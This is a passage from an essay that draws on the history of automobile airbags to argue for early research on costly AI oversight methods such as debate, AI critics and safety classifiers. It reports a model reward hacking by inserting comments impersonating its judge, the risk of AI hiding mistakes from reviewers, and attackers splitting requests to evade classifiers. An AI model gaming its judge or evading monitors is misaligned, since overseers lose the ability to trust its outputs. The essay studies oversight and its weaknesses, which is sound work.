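The history of side airbags gives this some support. In May 1999 NHTSA asked the industry to propose safety standards for them, before anyone had reported a serious injury. According to Albaum, carmakers, suppliers and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published test procedures in August 2000 that used dummies of children and small adults placed close to the bag. Companies committed to following them without a federal rule. But they had just seen what frontal airbags could do to children, and by then safety helped to sell cars, neither of which was true in 1975.

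A better argument for waiting is that by the 1990s the public was more willing to accept airbags despite the deaths they caused. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026) treats the outcry over children's deaths in 1996 as a crisis that threatened the spread of airbags. NHTSA could respond that airbags had saved well over a thousand people. In the late 1970s they had saved few, and Congress was already hostile, so a similar number of deaths might have ended the requirement for good.

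### Would belts first have been better?

In *Wrong Turn*, Gladwell (2001) argues that the airbag campaign was a mistake from the start. William Haddon and his followers, including Nader and Claybrook, thought of the airbag as a vaccine that would replace the seat belt, but it could only supplement the belt. Gladwell reports that NHTSA officials in the early 1970s estimated that airbags would save 28,000 people a year, until someone pointed out that fewer drivers than that died in frontal crashes.

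Meanwhile, the belt law in Victoria, Australia, raised seat belt use from 20 to 80 percent, and Canada, New Zealand, France and Germany followed within several years. The United States, which once had the lowest road death rates in the world, had fallen to eleventh place. Evans calculated for Gladwell that if American deaths had declined as fast as those in Canada or Australia between 1979 and 1997, about 160,000 fewer people would have died.

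Belts cannot explain all of that difference. NHTSA's 1984 estimates imply that raising belt use to 70 percent would have saved 6,720 people a year, or 128,000 over those 19 years, if use had otherwise stayed the same. But American belt use rose steeply after 1984, so the true figure is much smaller. Gladwell acknowledges that the countries also differed in other ways, including trends in drunk driving.

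Even so, his main point about priorities holds up. Nearly every car already had belts, so a law requiring people to wear them could save lives at once. The same NHTSA estimates imply that if every state had passed a belt law in 1975 instead of around 1985, about 32,000 more people would have survived with 40 percent belt use, or 67,000 with 70 percent. The lower figure is more realistic, because American belt use reached only 42 percent in the first years after states began passing laws, but it still exceeds the 27,000 for airbags on Adams's schedule. The two savings overlap, because an airbag does less for someone wearing a belt. NHTSA estimates that in 2017 belts saved 14,955 people, more than five times as many as airbags, and that another 2,549 would have lived if everyone had worn a belt.

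By the same reasoning, banning the interlock may have led to more deaths than any of the decisions about airbags. According to Mashaw and Harfst, safety advocates told Congress that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year. That estimate was probably too high, since many drivers had already found ways around the device.

It is unclear whether the airbag campaign prevented belt laws. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA under President Ford, told Gladwell that such laws might have passed if Nader had supported them. Richard Peet, a congressional staff member who started an organization to promote belts, said employees of Nader's organization accused him of betraying the airbag. Claybrook said that as head of NHTSA she wrote to every governor asking for a belt law and got no help. But one of her aides told Graham that she never made a dedicated effort. As late as 1984, she wrote that states were unlikely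 to pass belt laws and that the public was unlikely to accept them. Nader admitted to Gladwell that belt use had risen far higher than he expected.

They misjudged the public, but so did the state legislators who rejected dozens of belt bills in the 1970s. Carmakers said they preferred belts to airbags, but they began campaigning state by state for belt laws only after Dole's rule gave them a reason to. Albaum therefore argues, contrary to Gladwell, that the pressure for airbags finally got belt laws passed. Other countries passed belt laws without such a threat, so Nader's support might have won over a few states in the 1970s, but probably not most of them.

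## What does the delay imply for costly AI oversight?

In 1968, chemists began adapting sodium azide to inflate airbags, and American cars still used it in the mid-1990s. Carmakers resisted using the chemists' work for years, but it eventually saved lives. Some researchers are now developing AI oversight methods that cost extra and that developers may be reluctant to adopt. The airbag's history suggests that such research can be worthwhile even if adoption comes much later.

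The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this argument best for cheap methods that developers already find useful, such as automatic review of computer code. The evidence is weaker for debate between AI models, which works in some experiments but has no equivalent of a crash test. AI systems also change so quickly that a method may be outdated before anyone adopts it.

### Supervising work that people cannot easily judge

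AI developers often train a model by having people or other models rate its answers, then adjusting it to produce higher-rated answers. The training goes wrong if the rater cannot tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. Scalable oversight means methods that let people supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal more broadly, as enabling a weaker system, such as a person or an older AI model, to supervise a stronger one reliably.

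In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. The judge only has to decide which side has the better case, not solve the problem. If training rewards the winner, each model can earn reward by exposing the other's mistakes. In some versions, one model gives an answer and the other attacks it.

Developers can also train a model to point out flaws in an answer, so that a human judge can read the criticism alongside the answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an experiment in which people evaluating summaries found about 50 percent more flaws when they also saw a model's critiques.

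### What oversight costs a developer

AI researchers call the extra burden of making a system safe an "alignment tax." *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post by the safety researcher Jan Leike, divides it into lost performance, the effort and money spent on development, and the delay before release.

Debate can involve all of these. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that training with debate took more steps to reach its best performance than ordinary training. To keep training stable, the team made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the size. Half of each batch of examples taught the model to solve problems, and the other half taught it to criticize. If progress were proportional to both the size of the adjustments and the number of problem-solving examples, the model would need eight times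 as many steps, though training is rarely that simple. Using separate models for the two roles would also double the memory required.

A human judge's time may be the largest expense. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures that time by the fewest bits of a debate the judge must check to decide correctly. It proves that this number can be very small even for complex problems. But the proof is about mathematical functions, and a human judge can misunderstand what they read.

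The main cost of a critic is often false alarms. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI decides whether its code reviewer should report a possible bug. If *p* is the probability that the report is correct, *S* the cost it would save, *V* the cost of checking it and *F* the damage from a false alarm, the report is worth

*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F*.

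For example, suppose a correct report saves an hour, checking any report takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The reviewer should report a bug only if the report is more than 37.5 percent likely to be correct. Engineers stop using a tool that interrupts them too often, so OpenAI accepted that its reviewer would miss some bugs. Carmakers had learned something similar from the ignition interlock.

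### The case for research before adoption

Leike's post warns that companies in a highly competitive market cannot bear a large alignment tax. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a forum post, argues that research can lower the tax until companies are willing to accept it. It compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. It also points out that the leading developers all train models on human or AI ratings because they need to do so to compete, whether or not they care about safety.

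Such research could be valuable even if it isn't used right away. Airbag research that carmakers ignored for a decade would still have saved about 6,000 lives if it had shortened the wait by two years, based on the earlier estimate of about 3,000 lives for each year of delay.

This assumes that people will use the research when it is needed. Carmakers did not always do so. The passenger airbags of the early 1990s lacked the two-stage inflation that GM had offered in 1974.

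*Unsafe at Any Algorithm* (2026), a blog post, also compares AI with car safety. It argues that technology companies now object to regulation much as carmakers did, and mentions that airbags became compulsory only in 1998. It concludes that regulation, not the market, provides safety. The airbag is an awkward example because buyer demand led carmakers in the early 1990s to fit airbags faster than the rules required. The post also dates a viable airbag to the 1950s, more than a decade too early.

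Pike's *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster* (2025) calls for mandatory "seatbelts and airbags" for AI, such as requirements that systems be explainable and their results reproducible. By contrast, R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* argues that car safety advocates were wrong to assume that slowing down driverless cars would protect the public. Neither work uses the airbag's delay to argue for early research on oversight, so the comparison here is new.

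### Is there a method that works?

Kenton and colleagues provide the best evidence for debate as a training method. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems and had a weaker model judge its solutions. Without debate, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments impersonating it. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of the model's answers contained such comments. The judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.

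In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which gained whatever reward the solver lost. The judge stayed about as reliable throughout training, and the model kept its gains. Its best accuracy was 74.7 percent with debate, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers trained it with the answer key, so debate closed 45 percent of the gap between the last two.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote at length and won almost every debate because the judge favored long answers. The team thinks models trained by debate will learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

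Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without training, using code and logic puzzles. In three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge, adding a critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 points. In the other two, it made no difference. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. This is a plausible rule, but five pairings are too few to establish it.

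In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, then to read a short debate and choose again. About half the participants started with a false belief. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, gave 65.3 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the judges were still often wrong after a debate.

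In the same study, debate did not consistently help AI judges. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though the drop could be due to chance. The inconsistency matters because a developer cannot afford to have people judge millions of training examples and would have to rely on AI judges.

AI critics are already in everyday use. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer checks every proposed change to the company's own code, and that by October 2025 it was also handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company. When it comments, the programmer changes the code 52.7 percent of the time. In a talk of the same name, Trębacz presents the system as scalable oversight in practice. That description is fair, but engineers can still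 check most of these bugs themselves, so the reviewer has not been tested on work beyond human understanding.

Debate, as a method of AI oversight, is roughly where the airbag was in 1967, because researchers have shown that it can work under controlled conditions. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank oversight methods for AI agents doing open-ended work.

### Nothing like a crash test

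The closest equivalent of a crash test in AI oversight is a mathematics problem with a known answer. Kenton and colleagues hid the answers from the debaters and judge and used them only to measure the results.

But developers need scalable oversight most where there is no answer key, such as open-ended research or decisions that involve conflicting values. *FindTheFlaws* notes that accurately recording the errors in a long piece of reasoning is slow and expensive. Kenton and colleagues add that, outside mathematics, a judge may find it harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones. Without an answer key, they would have seen the judge's approval rise in the version without debate and could have mistaken it for success.

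Results also depend on details of the test. In one of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, the benefit of debate fell from 14 points to 7.3 when the judge was given simpler instructions than usual. A regulator who wanted to require debate would have to specify the judge, its instructions and the problems as carefully as NHTSA had to specify its crash-test dummy after the *Chrysler* ruling.

Experience in use will not easily fill the gap. NHTSA could eventually measure the effect of airbags by comparing deaths in cars with and without them. At OpenAI, programmers act on 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on code that the company's AI wrote and 53 percent of its comments on code that people wrote. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer still works on AI-written code. However, the comparison does not measure the bugs that the reviewer misses, which matter most if an AI system has learned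 to hide its mistakes.

### Costs can fall quickly

The clearest measurements of a safety measure becoming less burdensome come from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get dangerous information from its models, such as how to make chemical weapons. They are not a form of scalable oversight, but they place the same kind of burden on a developer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was less practical to deploy because it needed extra computing and mistakenly refused some requests.

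Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figures for the first and last systems below. The middle two figures are estimates, calculated from the increases and reductions Anthropic reported for each redesign.

| System | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First version, 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | About 36% | |
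| Cheap classifier first, expensive one only for suspicious cases | About 7% | |
| Same, with a probe of the model's internal activity as the first stage, 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

Anthropic first made the system harder to defeat, which raised its cost, and then found cheaper ways to run it. This took about a year. Airbags became affordable only with mass production, but a software developer can test a cheaper design without building a factory.

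Oversight may also become cheaper. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique provided nearly all the benefit of a longer debate. Further speeches changed few verdicts, so a developer who only wants to check answers could leave them out. Trębacz and colleagues report that their reviewer catches a large share of known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code.

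Both savings have limits. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, an extra round of debate did help, so shorter debates may not be enough when the judge is much weaker than the debaters. As OpenAI cut its reviewer's computing budget, the reviewer lost accuracy faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

### What the law requires

American states have begun to regulate developers of the most powerful AI models, known as frontier models. Before California's SB 53, these developers mostly made voluntary commitments, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for identifying and reducing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that they must do so annually. An analysis for a California State Assembly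 committee called the bill a "light-touch approach" based on transparency.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes parts of the European Union's AI Act as requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

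| Law | Main requirement | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety plan | No required outside audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Assess and disclose risks | No required outside audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess and disclose risks | Independent auditor every year, from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and disclose risks | For many products, the manufacturer declares that it complies |

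The Illinois audit requirement comes closest to outside enforcement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the requirement applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. An auditor can hold a developer to the promises in its safety plan, and those promises could eventually include using debate or critics. But a developer can comply with any of these laws without using either.

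The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI regulation should start with transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Standard 208, by contrast, required carmakers to achieve a measured result. The airbag rules of 1970 demanded more than anyone could yet build, which gives the paper's argument some support.

Stronger federal rules are possible. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care could give developers a legal reason to adopt an oversight method once it was affordable and known to work. The draft would also override state AI laws, and a House proposal would do so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of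 state laws* (2026). If Congress overrides state laws without setting strong requirements of its own, developers could face less pressure than they do now.

### Insurers and courts

Insurers campaigned for airbags for years. With AI, some insurers are trying to avoid the risk altogether.

Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three standard clauses that exclude losses caused by generative AI from business liability policies. More insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but nobody yet knows how many will use them. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) notes that the standard exclusion is optional and that existing policies may still cover some AI losses. Analysts quoted by Reinsurance News said insurers were adding exclusions before any claims had appeared.

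An insurer that excludes AI losses saves nothing when AI becomes safer, so it has no financial reason to campaign for oversight. The uninsured company bears the whole loss and may demand safer products from developers. Insurers could also start covering AI losses again. The law firm Fenwick compares AI with cyberattacks, which insurers first excluded from ordinary policies and later covered under special ones. Insurers selling special AI policies could charge lower premiums to companies that use well-tested oversight, though similar discounts for airbags persuaded few buyers.

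Insurance Journal also cites a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, which found that AI-related lawsuits rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025. Most of these lawsuits have concerned matters like copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies told their investors, so they put little pressure on a developer to use debate or critics. To create that pressure, people would need to sue over harm that an available oversight method could have prevented, as crash victims sued over cars without airbags.

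### The detachable belt problem

A rule requiring AI developers to use debate could fail in the same way as the 1977 passive restraint rule, which carmakers planned to meet with detachable belts.

In Elasky and colleagues' two unsuccessful pairings, for example, the judge received a critic's comments before deciding, so a regulator with a checklist would have approved both. But the extra computing did not improve the judge's decisions. The critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the comments without checking them. In one pairing, the judge verified the answer in 67 to 82 percent of cases without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one.

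The researchers suggest testing, before using debate, whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A law could require a similar test, which would be harder to satisfy with a token system than a requirement for "debate" or "human oversight" alone. The test would still need problems with known answers, so developers might pass it on mathematics and code while their oversight failed on other work.

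Self-certification makes token compliance easier. The GW Regulatory Studies Center notes that the EU's approach relies on manufacturers to declare that their own products comply, although general-purpose AI has separate rules. Carmakers also tested their own cars, but NHTSA could buy one and crash it to check. An outside auditor would need similar access to a developer's models.

Even an effective method can lead to complacency. Trębacz and colleagues warn that engineers may treat a clean automatic review as a guarantee and stop looking for problems themselves.

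### A delay of decades would be too long

Airbag research remained useful through more than two decades of delay because drivers in 1995 hit the steering wheel for the same reasons as drivers in 1970.

AI systems change, so an oversight method that works on today's models might fail on those of 2040. OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model that finds bugs in code, in June 2024. It was not suitable for practical use, and within 18 months the company had replaced it with a reviewer that could run code and examine a whole project. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others in which every oversight method tested succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

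Unlike a wall in a crash test, AI models and the people who misuse them can also adapt to a safeguard. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to impersonate the judge because this earned a reward. Attackers got around Anthropic's first classifiers by splitting a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces.

Delaying AI oversight may also do a different kind of harm than delaying airbags did. Each year without airbags led to about the same number of deaths, and carmakers could correct a dangerous design after the first deaths. If an AI failure were irreversible, nobody could learn from it in time. Suppose, for illustration, that without a certain oversight method there is a 1 percent chance of such a failure each year. The chance would be about 3 percent over three years and about 25 percent over 28 years, the time from 1970 to 1998.

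The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades, because people and organizations adopt new methods more slowly than researchers invent them. Slow adoption would leave more time to develop oversight for many uses of AI, but it would help less with risks from developers' own models, which they can use as soon as training ends.

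### Why adoption might come sooner

Developers pay for much of this research themselves. Google DeepMind ran the largest debate experiment described here, OpenAI built its own code reviewer, and Anthropic built its own classifiers. This suggests that they expect to use some of the results. They could still abandon the work, as GM did when it canceled its airbags after spending heavily on them. OpenAI's reviewer also helps the company write better software, so it would probably have built one even without concern for safety. Outside funding may do more good where the commercial benefit is less obvious, such as testing debate on questions without a known answer. Elasky and colleagues had support from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder.

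Software can also spread much faster than airbags, which became common on the road only as people replaced their old cars. OpenAI took about 16 months to go from a critic it could not deploy to one that reviewed over 100,000 outside changes a day. A company that runs its model on its own servers can add a critic for every user at once. Debate training would take longer because it would reach users only with the next model. Neither method would change copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

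The strongest reason to research AI oversight early is that pressure for safety can arrive suddenly, and a ready method can shorten the delay. Carmakers dismantled their passive restraint programs after the 1981 rescission, so they could not comply quickly when the courts revived the issue. Federal contracts helped keep the few remaining airbag suppliers in business.

Oversight methods would need similar upkeep. Somebody would have to keep the software working, employ people who understand it and repeat the tests on each new generation of models. If a serious accident or a new law then gave developers a reason to adopt a method, they could start using it within months.
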